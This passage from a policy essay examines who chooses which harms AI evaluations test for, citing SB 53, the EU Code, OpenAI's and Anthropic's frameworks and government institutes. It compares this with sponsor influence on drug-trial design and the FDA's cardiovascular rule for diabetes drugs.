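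Fraud against ten million people is more likely to be considered under the Code than under California's law. The AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of effects that can spread at scale, and it has no single-incident rule, so a developer could add the losses together. But the developer could also conclude that fraud is not a systemic risk of its model. The open-ended part of the Code therefore allows a wide range of harms to be considered but leaves the initial judgment to the developer.

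The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) also applies only to models, not to the products ("AI systems") that companies build with them. When a harm comes mainly from a product's design, as with a companion app built to be hard to leave, it may be difficult to trace to the model alone.

The European Partnership for Democracy (2025), a civil society group, welcomed the inclusion of harmful manipulation but called the treatment of democracy too vague. Democracy appears under only one of the specified risks, manipulation, and the group wanted more precise wording on elections and civic participation. The recent history of persuasion testing suggests that a developer can satisfy a vague duty with a very modest test.

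Until April 2025, OpenAI assessed before release whether its models could persuade or manipulate people. It stopped when it published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, saying that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not meet its criteria for tracked risks. It referred to its definition of severe harm but did not explain which of the five criteria persuasion failed. OpenAI said it would rely on rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of influence operations, and support for standards and laws that help people trace the origin of digital content.

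Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the decision for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a policy researcher, said it ignored context, because persuasion might be extremely dangerous for children, people who know little about AI or people living under authoritarian governments. Radsch's objection is the more serious one for OpenAI's method, because a threshold based on total casualties doesn't account for who is easiest to manipulate.

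An AI safety researcher who asked to remain anonymous defended the change, saying that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and is a vaguer and more ambivalent danger than help with a biological weapon. A model can indeed use the same skill to talk someone into a scam or out of a conspiracy theory, and Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. But that research also shows that people can measure at least one kind of persuasion. OpenAI had been assessing persuasion too, so it had some method, even if the results were hard to interpret.

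European politicians were arguing about the same harm that spring. Some Members of the European Parliament complained that a draft of the Code had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final version, published in July 2025, listed harmful manipulation among the four specified risks.

In May 2026, OpenAI included harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet European and Californian rules. The framework defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, with influence operations and election interference among the examples. It sets out three tiers of capability for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but has only a short paragraph on manipulation, with no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" because the risk area is so new, which is odd because it had treated persuasion as a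 tracked category until the previous year.

OpenAI also says that monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than evaluations before it. This is partly convincing for influence operations, because their success depends on the accounts that spread the propaganda and the people who see it, which laboratory tests leave out. However, monitoring cannot delay a release, and it finds an operation only after someone has started it. OpenAI may review activity on other platforms as well as its own, but catching a user who writes propaganda is much easier than finding out how it affected readers. The EU's AI Office instead presented usage data as a complement to testing before release at a meeting of the Code's signatories in July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

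A law can make a company write about a harm without persuading the company that the harm is important. European rules got manipulation back into an OpenAI framework, but OpenAI still decides what evidence it needs. It has no manipulation threshold that would trigger stronger safeguards, and its *Preparedness Framework*, which it still uses to manage the most serious risks, leaves out persuasion. Anthropic also separates its legal duties from its own priorities. It declines to adopt a statutory definition of catastrophic risk in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

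### Government institutes and the White House Accord

A government that runs its own tests can choose which harms to test for without waiting for a developer to do so. But ministers and officials decide what its institute works on, and the British and American governments both changed their institutes' priorities in 2025.

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It told the institute to concentrate on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This remit is wider than SB 53 in one useful respect, because it includes ordinary crimes committed with AI, but it is narrower than a general concern with safety. After the change, someone wrongly rejected for a job because of a biased model would have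 less reason to expect help from the institute.

In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable" risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries. That September, CAISI published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The comparison covered security, but also cost, performance and how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. These are reasonable questions for a government to ask, but they reflect its interest in competing with China as well as the dangers to users.

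Neither change of remit required evidence that bias had become less harmful or that Chinese models had become more harmful. Elected governments, which voters can remove, are entitled to set priorities. But independence from AI companies did not protect the institutes' agendas from politics, and work on a harm can end at the next reorganisation if it depends on one government's interest.

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

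The companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due and will probably have agreed at least an initial scope by then, which gives them some influence over the audits. The standards could still require auditors to ask whether a company is looking for the right dangers, but auditors usually check controls against a stated policy. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI had followed every step of its *Preparedness Framework* and have no reason to mention persuasion, because the framework does not include it.

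### Who sets the scope when outsiders test

Limited access to a model constrains outside evaluators even while they are designing a test. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford's AI governance programme, explains that a set of fixed questions may work on any model, but a method that draws out hidden abilities often needs repeated trial and error on one particular model. Developers are most reluctant to allow this before release, when they are protecting trade secrets, yet that is when a bad result could still change their plans. The memo suggests giving researchers special interfaces or letting outsiders work on the company's own servers. Governments could also require companies to grant access.

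Contracts and funding also limit evaluators. An evaluator who needs repeat business from the company it tests has a motive to produce favourable results. Thurnherr and colleagues add that small evaluators unsure of their legal liability may accept exploitative contracts. The same pressures could affect which questions evaluators choose. A firm that makes its living from cybersecurity tests may be truthful about every model it tests and still never propose a study of emotional dependence that no client has asked for.

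OpenAI decides whether to invite outside testers, and the invitation covers only the categories of capability it already tracks. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, it works with third parties to test a model if it "deems" that the release warrants deeper testing of those capabilities, and if a suitable evaluator is available. Its Safety Advisory Group may also ask independent experts for their opinion of the evidence. Someone who wants to test for another harm can do so on the public version of a model, but has no right to earlier or deeper access.

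SB 53 does little to change this. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and summarise in its reports how much they were involved. A company that made little use of outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

Anthropic's rules are more detailed and address conflicts of interest. Version 3.4 of its policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report when a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits information that matters for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Reviewers must have significant experience with dangerous capability evaluations and good reason to be candid. Anthropic says they should not be teams whose revenue and success depend entirely on it and similar companies. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial stake in Anthropic,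 and its reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and the trust must approve them.

A reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, with redactions only where the law or Anthropic's legal rights require them. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The review must cover whether the report contains enough information, whether the reasoning is sound, where the reviewer disagrees and how Anthropic could reduce the risks. Reviewers can publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how Anthropic has treated them.

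These protections are strong for a reviewer who thinks Anthropic has misjudged a risk, but weaker for one who thinks it has chosen the wrong risks. A reviewer can object to the company's criteria for selecting threats but cannot make it add a threat. The expertise requirement makes sense for checking whether a model was hiding its abilities, but it also excludes most people who know a harm from experience, such as fraud investigators or teachers.

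### Independence and the choice of risks

The Oxford memo is a serious attempt to work out who should develop a given test. Thurnherr and colleagues compare four routes:

| Who develops the evaluation | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A government institute | Independence, security, access to classified information | Expensive, and does little to support other evaluators |
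| A government institute with contractors | Specialist knowledge, fairly easy oversight, access to classified information | Expensive and harder to coordinate |
| Third parties, with grants from institutes or AI companies | More evaluators, room for experiments, chances to repeat results | Less quality control and public accountability |
| The AI company | Expertise and low cost | Conflict of interest and less oversight |

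The memo's abstract mentions nine criteria for choosing among these routes, but the text lists eight under numbered headings. Four concern the risk: how specialised the necessary knowledge is, whether the work involves sensitive or classified information, how urgent the test is, and how strong the developer's incentives are to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it requires, how much it costs, what technical skills it requires, and how easily others can verify that the test works. The memo's worked examples also include how uncertain the risk is, which may be the ninth criterion.

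Decision-makers applying the criteria first rule out anyone who lacks the necessary skills, access, money or clearance. They then ask who among the rest could develop a good test fastest, who is independent enough given the seriousness of the risk, and whether a public body would notice if the test did not work. For detailed instructions on advanced biological weapons, the memo recommends that governments develop the tests themselves, because the work may involve classified information and extensive access to the model. For hacking, and for help with biological weapons that relies on unclassified information, it recommends funding several third parties and possibly requiring AI companies to develop tests that others can verify.

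This process gives quite a clear answer for a test of whether a model can run telephone scams. The test needs no classified information. Investigators, banks and victims' groups know how the scams work, and testers could study many of them through the public version of a model. The victims bear the losses, so the developer has less incentive than they do to prevent the harm. By the memo's reasoning, a government could pay third parties to build this test without waiting for a developer, but someone first has to decide that telephone scams deserve one.

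The criteria assume that somebody has already picked a risk, so they do not settle that decision. Thurnherr and colleagues recognise that developing an evaluation includes generating risk models and turning them into questions a test can answer. They suggest that governments publish guidelines on which tests they want, but warn that overconfident guidelines could discourage evaluators from trying anything else. A government awarding grants could name the questions itself or invite proposals, a choice that medical research funders also face. Thurnherr and colleagues do not offer a method for deciding which risks should come first, which they say would take more research on the size of the various risks.

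The argument for independence might also apply to the choice of risks. If a developer should not design the test that could delay its own product, perhaps it should not decide which harms to test for either, since leaving out a harm avoids a bad result more reliably than designing a lenient test for it. Public bodies do not profit from a release, and the memo proposes giving them a larger role when both AI companies and third parties have competing incentives. It also suggests that public bodies negotiate access for outside evaluators, partly to see whether the contracts address the right risks.

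But governments have interests of their own. Public health officials often fund or commission research to help them make decisions. *How governments influence public health research* (Senior, Teimouri and colleagues, 2025) warns that official involvement can pull researchers away from normal academic practice and threaten the integrity of their work. Because the paper is a scoping review, which maps existing publications, it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. The AI institutes offer more direct evidence of government influence. The British government made bias a lower priority for its institute, and the American government made Chinese models a higher priority for its own.

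California's SB 53 and New York's law both exclude lawful activity by the federal government from their definitions of catastrophic risk. There is probably a sound legal reason for this, since states have limited power to regulate the federal government. But if a federal agency lawfully used a model in a way that killed 200 people, those deaths would fall outside both definitions. People harmed by a government's use of AI therefore can't assume that a government will ask the right question about it.

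Public bodies still have one clear advantage over companies: people can argue with them before they decide. Anyone can compare the two versions of New York's bill and see that the treatment of dispersed losses changed. Members of the European Parliament objected to the draft Code while there was still time to revise it. When OpenAI dropped persuasion, outside critics responded the next day, after the decision had been made. An open process lets people see what legislators removed and ask them to put it back, but it does not guarantee a better list of harms. New York's process produced a narrower definition for fraud.

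That advantage most helps groups that can follow a bill through several drafts, and AI developers are much better at this than ten million people who have each lost $500. Giving the choice to a public body would reduce the developers' direct control over the agenda, but they could still influence it by lobbying, supplying expertise and deciding how much access to allow. The victims would need a way to take part even if none of them had enough at stake to hire a lobbyist.

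## How a drug company's choice of question shapes a trial's result

For decades, researchers have compared company-funded drug trials with those funded by others. Their findings are probably the best available evidence on what happens when a product's maker chooses the questions asked about it. A sponsor can influence which questions get studied, how researchers try to answer them, and how much of what they find becomes public. All three kinds of influence tend to make the published record favor the sponsor's drug, so they are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. Publishing every result, for example, would not get a neglected question studied.

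### Which questions companies pay to answer

The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) describes a review in which Fabbri, Bero and colleagues collected 36 articles on corporate influence over research agendas. Nineteen compared research topics by funder and showed that companies tend to favour work on products, processes or activities they can sell. Seven drew on internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, which revealed plans to steer whole fields towards topics that supported the companies' policy positions and protected them from lawsuits. In the other ten, researchers described their experience, and their views on industry's proper role tended to depend on whether they accepted its money.

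In medicine, this preference produces many studies of drugs and devices and few of treatments that nobody can own. *Randomised trials in context* (Pearce, Raman and Turner, 2015) gives the example of exercise for depression. Some evidence suggests that exercise works about as well as drugs, but no company can patent it, and trials are scarce.

*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* (Akl and Khamis, 2019) cites a study of projects that the food industry sponsored. About 40% of them looked at lack of physical activity as a cause of ill health, and 10% looked at highly processed food.

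Each of those projects may have been sound. As *The Science for Profit Model* points out, a company can fund good research whose focus guarantees a "safe" outcome. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the Sydney review, calls the more deliberate version "distracting research" in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Five tobacco companies paid for a centre to study indoor air. Its peer-reviewed projects covered topics such as carpet fumes and whether office plants improve the air, but none examined second-hand smoke.

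This evidence shows more clearly what research companies fund than what research they prevent. A drug company can be expected to study drugs, and the nineteen comparisons cannot show what other researchers would have done with the money. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that scholars disagree about whether commercial funding has skewed academic research much at all. Many studies of this question rely on researchers' own accounts, and researchers may not notice the influence. Internal documents avoid that problem, but many became public through lawsuits, so they over-represent companies that ended up in court.

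### Choosing a comparison the drug can win

Once a company has decided to test a drug, it has to decide what to compare it with. *Equipoise, design bias, and randomized controlled trials* (Fries and Krishnan, 2004) examined research summaries from the American College of Rheumatology's 2001 meetings. It included every randomised trial that acknowledged company sponsorship, included a drug from that sponsor and had a clinical endpoint. All 45 of these trials favoured the sponsor's drug.

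In 32 of the trials, one group received a placebo, and earlier studies had probably suggested that the drug would beat it. According to Fries and Krishnan, company staff and consultants plan a trial by discussing what they know about the drug and its competitors. They then choose the patients, doses, length, endpoints and comparators that are likely to produce a positive result and satisfy the FDA. Fries had often taken part in this process, which he considers mostly reasonable.

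Fries and Krishnan looked at only one specialty at one meeting, and they classified the trials from summaries alone. Researchers may also be keener to present successes than failures at a conference. But newer figures from other fields are fairly similar. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* counts 303 trials with only industry funding, of which 279 (92%) favoured the sponsor's product. Of the 106 trials funded jointly by companies and other funders, 85 (80%) did.

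Weak comparators probably explain part of this. In *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, Gazendam, Slawaska-Eng and colleagues (2022) examined 157 trials of biologics, which are drugs derived from living organisms. Among the trials they could compare, 94 of 110 with industry funding had a positive main result (85%), against 16 of 24 without it (67%). Industry-funded trials were also more likely to use a placebo or no comparator at all. The paper's text gives these figures as 78% and 49%, but its counts, 79 of 116 and 17 of 35, work out to 68% and 49%, which is still a sizeable gap. When Gazendam and colleagues compared only trials with the same kind of comparator, the difference in results was no longer statistically significant, but some of those groups were too small to support a firm conclusion.

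A placebo can be the right comparator if no good treatment exists. But companies often avoid comparing their drugs with their rivals'. Akl and Khamis cite a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the same company's drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can't show that a rival's drug is better.

A company can also bias a trial against a rival's drug. Pearce and colleagues mention giving that drug at the wrong dose or for the wrong length of time. If the dose is too low, the drug looks weak, and if it is too high, the side effects look worse than they would in practice.

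Trials of statins, which lower cholesterol, offer a useful check on the effect of funding because competing companies make the drugs. Which of two statins works better should not depend on who paid for the trial. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) analysed 192 trials that compared a statin with another drug. Among the 95 industry-funded trials, after adjustment for features such as blinding and sample size, the odds of a result favouring the drug under test were about 20 times as high if its own maker had paid. The odds of a favourable conclusion were about 35 times as high.

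A rise in favourable results from 20% to 83% would be enough to produce an odds ratio of 20, so the ratio does not mean that favourable results were 20 times as common. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 93, but even an odds ratio of 4 is large for a factor unrelated to the drugs' chemistry. Bero and colleagues worked from published trials, so they could not tell how much of the effect came from trial design and how much from leaving unfavourable results unpublished.

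Convenient endpoints are also common in trials with no declared industry funding. Of the 192 statin trials, 189 measured only surrogates such as cholesterol levels, and not heart attacks, strokes or deaths. These included nearly all the trials without such funding, so time and cost must be part of the reason. Pearce and colleagues report a similar gap in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Of 107 registered trials, 58 measured survival, 10 made it their main outcome, and none compared rival treatments head to head. For eczema, researchers could choose from at least 13 named severity scales, as well as modified and unpublished ones, which gives a sponsor plenty of room to pick a scale that suits its drug.

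### Design bias without falsified results

Design bias is the tilt in results that comes from choosing studies already likely to favour the sponsor. It can be large even if every trial is honest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 100 candidate drugs and could run a trial of each against the existing treatment. Half of the drugs really are better. The final trial finds a benefit in 90% of the cases where there is one and in 2.5% of the cases where there isn't. If the company ran all 100 trials, it could expect this many favourable results:

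50 × 0.90 + 50 × 0.025 = 46.25

That is about 46%. Now suppose the company first runs a small pilot study of each drug, which passes 80% of the better drugs and 10% of the rest. Forty better drugs and five others go on to a final trial. The company can then expect:

40 × 0.90 + 5 × 0.025 = 36.125

With 45 trials run, the share of favourable results has risen from 46% to about 80%, although nobody has falsified a number or hidden a final trial. The company did not run the 55 trials that looked least promising. Anyone who saw only the final trials might think that four out of five of its drugs were improvements, when the true share was half.

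Patients benefit from the pilots, which cut the share of favourable results that are wrong from about 1 in 37 to about 1 in 290. The main drawback is that the pilots also reject ten drugs that really were better.

A different company could reach the same success rate in a much less useful way. Suppose it runs no pilots and tests all 100 drugs against a placebo. Ninety of them are better than a placebo, including the 50 that are better than the existing treatment. It can expect:

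90 × 0.90 + 10 × 0.025 = 81.25

The second company's success rate is 81%, which doesn't distinguish it from the first company. But nearly all of the first company's winning drugs are better than the existing treatment, compared with only 45 of the second company's 81. A high success rate can therefore come from testing good drugs or from asking an easy question, and a reader has to look at the comparator to find out which.

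Neither method would easily produce the rheumatology trials' 45 successes out of 45. If each trial had an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, all 45 would succeed about once in 20,000 attempts. Even at 95%, all 45 would succeed only about one time in ten. The perfect score probably reflects a mixture of screening, easy comparators and some failed trials that were never presented at the meeting.

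### What companies report

Some failed trials do disappear from the published record. Pearce and colleagues describe a comparison between 42 antidepressant trials that companies submitted to the Swedish drug regulator and the papers that resulted. Nineteen of the 21 positive trials appeared as papers of their own, but only six of the 21 negative ones did. A doctor who read those 25 papers would have seen a success rate of 76%, instead of the 50% across all 42 trials.

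Fries and Krishnan thought that this effect was usually much smaller. They cite a study of cancer trials, which found that researchers had published 81% of the positive trials and 70% of the negative ones. At those rates, selective publication would raise the 80% in the pilot example only to about 82%. The effect evidently varies a lot between fields.

Companies can also publish a trial but change what they report about it. Akl and Khamis report that internal company documents on the drug gabapentin and the published papers gave different numbers of randomised patients for 3 of 10 trials. Bero describes cases in which a company replaced the planned main outcome with another that happened to be statistically significant.

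The most thorough summary of the sponsorship evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017 for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. They drew on 75 papers, which according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* compared more than 8,000 trials. They expressed each difference as a risk ratio, the proportion of industry-sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the proportion of other studies with that feature.

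| What they compared | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

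A ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 76 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies would. This difference is much smaller than the rheumatology or statin figures, and it is a better guide to the usual size of the effect. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence for this ratio as moderate, the evidence on conclusions as low, and the evidence on harms as very low. The confidence interval for harms is wide enough to allow a large difference in either direction.

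The risk ratio of 0.83 bears most directly on reporting. It means that the written conclusions of industry-sponsored studies matched the results less often, which matters because many busy readers skip to the conclusions. The risk ratio of 1.27 for favourable results is harder to interpret, because the excess may come from promising drugs, weak comparators or failed trials going unpublished, and the review cannot separate these. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks for bias do not explain the difference. Those checks cover things such as random assignment, blinding and patients who drop out, but not whether the comparator was strong enough to make the trial a meaningful test.

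### What the companies' defence answers

In *Equipoise, design bias and randomized controlled trials*, Fries and Krishnan defend design bias. They ask whether companies should instead run large trials of drugs that nobody expects to work. A trial may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and it exposes patients to whatever is wrong with the drug. In the pilot example, screening reduces the number of large trials from 50 to 5 for drugs that are no better than the comparison treatment. A published comment on the article agrees that companies' research departments cannot usually afford trials that are likely to fail.

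The trials are often well made, too. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between industry-sponsored and other studies in random assignment, follow-up or selective reporting of outcomes, and the industry-sponsored studies did better on blinding. Company-funded studies also don't always report the largest effects. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies and found larger effects in those without industry money. One plausible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials loses a great deal of money if it overestimates a drug's effect.

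Screening can explain a high success rate without any cheating, and it also explains why a sponsor's drug usually beats a placebo. But it doesn't explain the statin results, because two rival companies cannot both have picked the better of the same two drugs. Nor does it explain why a trial would measure cholesterol instead of heart attacks. In *Ethics of randomised controlled trials*, Ashcroft (2004) replied to Fries and Krishnan that the outcomes sponsors care about often differ from those that patients and clinicians want. Screening makes a company more efficient at answering the questions it has chosen, but it doesn't help people who need other questions answered.

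The defence also applies poorly to AI. A drug company that drops its weak candidates ends up testing better drugs, which can protect the public. But if an AI developer dropped the tests that its model was likely to fail and released the model anyway, the model would be just as dangerous.

### The heart trials of diabetes drugs

In most of the trials described so far, a favourable result means that researchers found a benefit, but in a safety test it means that they found no harm. A sponsor can get that result by running a test too small to detect harm. Dangerous capability evaluations have the same weakness, so it helps to look at a case in which a regulator made companies answer a safety question properly.

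People with type 2 diabetes have too much sugar in their blood, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over many years. The FDA approved drugs for the disease mainly on evidence that they lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. HbA1c was a reasonable surrogate for damage to small blood vessels. But heart disease is the leading cause of death in these patients, and a drug can lower blood sugar and still harm the heart.

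The FDA (2018) recounts several earlier warnings in a review of the episode. In trials of muraglitazar, 35 of 2,374 patients on the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 in the comparison groups. In 2007, Nissen and Wolski pooled 42 trials of rosiglitazone, a drug already on sale, and estimated that it raised the risk of heart attack by 43%. A year later, a trial of very strict blood sugar control reported 257 deaths among patients under strict control and 203 among those under ordinary control.

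The FDA responded with new guidance, *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), asking sponsors to show that any new drug for type 2 diabetes did not raise cardiovascular risk unacceptably, even if earlier studies had given no hint of a problem. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the sponsor would generally have to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. The FDA also asked sponsors to enrol older and sicker patients, run trials for longer than the usual three to six months, and have an independent committee judge each heart attack or stroke without knowing which treatment the patient had received. These were recommendations, but a company seeking approval had strong reason to follow them.

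The amount of evidence grew enormously. The original trial programmes for saxagliptin, liraglutide and alogliptin had recorded 40, 38 and 18 cardiovascular events. The later heart trials of the same drugs recorded 1,222, 1,302 and 621. A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. If two groups of equal size have the same number of events, *N* in total, the 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from 1/*k* to *k*, where

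*k* = exp(1.96 × √(4/*N*))

With 40 events, *k* is about 1.86, so a study that found no difference would still be compatible with an 86% increase in risk. With 1,222 events, *k* is about 1.12. A sponsor with the smaller study could truthfully have said that it had seen no sign of harm, but this would have been almost no evidence that the drug was safe. The main liraglutide trials had also excluded people with significant cardiovascular disease, which made the problem worse.

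By 2018, sponsors had completed eight heart trials. None found an increase in the main outcome, a combination of cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke, and some found a reduction. In the trial of empagliflozin, 10.5% of patients on the drug had one of these events, against 12.1% on placebo, according to *Clinical Evidence and Proposed Mechanisms for Cardiovascular and Kidney Benefits*. *Empagliflozin, cardiovascular outcomes, and mortality in type 2 diabetes* reports that 5.7% of patients on the drug died of any cause, against 8.3% on placebo. Boehringer Ingelheim and Eli Lilly paid for the trial, which addressed a question the regulator had pressed on them. They gained a valuable new use for their drug when the FDA later approved empagliflozin for reducing cardiovascular deaths in patients with both diabetes and heart disease.

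The larger trials also found possible harms that the FDA had not been looking for. Saxagliptin raised hospital admissions for heart failure by about 27% (interval 7% to 51%). *Glucagon and heart in type 2 diabetes* calls this totally unexpected and notes that the guidance did not require sponsors to measure heart failure. The trials of canagliflozin found more amputations. The FDA could not tell whether these findings were due to the particular drugs or to differences in how the sponsors had designed the trials.

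Such trials required many patients, more than 160,000 since 2008 according to *New Antihyperglycemic Drugs and Heart Failure*. Work in 2013 refuted the alarm over rosiglitazone that had done much to prompt the rule, according to *Narrative review of data supporting alternate first-line therapies over metformin*. In March 2020, the FDA withdrew the guidance and proposed a replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). The agency noted that none of the trials had found the increased risk of heart attack and stroke it had feared, and that its advisers preferred to base later trials on specific warning signs. But it did not return to the old arrangement. The draft recommends at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to a new drug in the final-stage trials, and at least 600 patients with established cardiovascular disease.

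Because of the rule, doctors learned that several widely used drugs were safe for the heart and that some were good for it, so the rule was more than a costly false alarm. Such trials have continued to find benefits. NEJM Clinician reports that in October 2025 the FDA approved semaglutide tablets for lowering cardiovascular risk, after a trial with nearly 10,000 patients. But the FDA had asked about harm, so the discovery of benefits was partly luck.

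The FDA chose the harm to test for and the largest increase in risk it would tolerate. The sponsors ran the trials because the FDA could keep their drugs off the market. But the FDA did not make them test their drugs against each other. All eight trials compared a drug with a placebo on top of usual care, so a doctor choosing between two of the new drugs still had no direct comparison.

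## Baselines, test subjects and thresholds in AI evaluations

A drug company gains from a weak comparator because its drug then looks more effective. An AI developer has the opposite incentive in a dangerous capability evaluation. It hopes to see little difference, and is most likely to see that if it compares its model with something nearly as dangerous.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers ask people to do a task that stands in for a harmful one. With older tools, 10% succeed. With AI models from rival companies, 25% succeed, and with the new model 30% do. The uplift is:

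- against older tools, 30% ÷ 10% = 3
- against rival models, 30% ÷ 25% = 1.2

The developer could truthfully write that its model triples the success rate, or that it adds five percentage points to what people can already get elsewhere. The threefold figure describes how much AI as a whole has added. The 1.2-fold figure describes how much difference it would make if this company kept this model off the market. Both are worth knowing, but a baseline made of rival models rises with every release. If six models come out in turn, and each raises the success rate 1.2-fold over the one before, the rate goes from 10% to

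10% × 1.2⁶ ≈ 30%

The rate has tripled, although no developer ever had to report more than a small increase.

### What developers compare their models with

For biology, OpenAI compares each model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" beyond what they could get from unlimited access to those tools. OpenAI kept this fixed baseline in the framework it published in May 2026. The baseline works against OpenAI's commercial interest because each new model is judged on everything AI has added since 2021, which makes expensive safeguards more likely. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI compares its researchers' output with what they could do in 2024.

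Anthropic is less consistent about baselines. Its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, which is a stronger baseline than OpenAI's. For known weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people but doesn't name a baseline.

OpenAI also considers rival models when it decides on safeguards. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

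One reasonable argument for this rule is that once a dangerous model is available elsewhere, tight restrictions on a similar one may inconvenience legitimate users while stopping few criminals. But every developer can make the same argument about its rivals. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival slows the resulting race to weaken safeguards, but it offers little protection if the rival has hardly any. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

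Anthropic calls it marginal risk analysis to argue that its own systems add relatively little to the risks other AI systems unavoidably pose. Earlier versions of its policy committed the company to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

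In its place, Anthropic accepted some duties to explain itself. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with rivals, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how this affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must also assess the absolute risk that remains from each threat, so it can't report only the small difference from competitors. GovAI points out that this lets the company signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even as it proceeds. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report only if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, and the policy does not define "major".

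The pattern from drug trials therefore applies only partly to AI evaluations. A company that tests its drug against a placebo has often chosen the comparator that makes the drug look best, whereas OpenAI chose the comparator least favorable to itself when it defined a dangerous level of biological capability. The company can use the more favorable comparator later, when it decides what to do about the danger, but both developers have at least promised to disclose when they rely on it.

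### Who takes the test

The test subjects should resemble the people in the threat model. OpenAI sets its High threshold for biology by what a model can do for novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background). Its Critical threshold concerns what a model can do for experts, or a model that can do the whole job with tools and no human help. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A trial with undergraduates can inform a decision about novices, but provides almost no evidence about what a model could do for such a team.

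Testing the model alone is cheaper than recruiting anyone, but it leaves out whether people can use what the model gives them. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the model by itself, and people with the model. They define uplift as

*U* = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

and synergy as

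*S* = performance with AI ÷ the better of person alone and model alone

If *S* is below 1, the combination does worse than one of its parts. The person may be ignoring good advice, for example, or asking poor questions.

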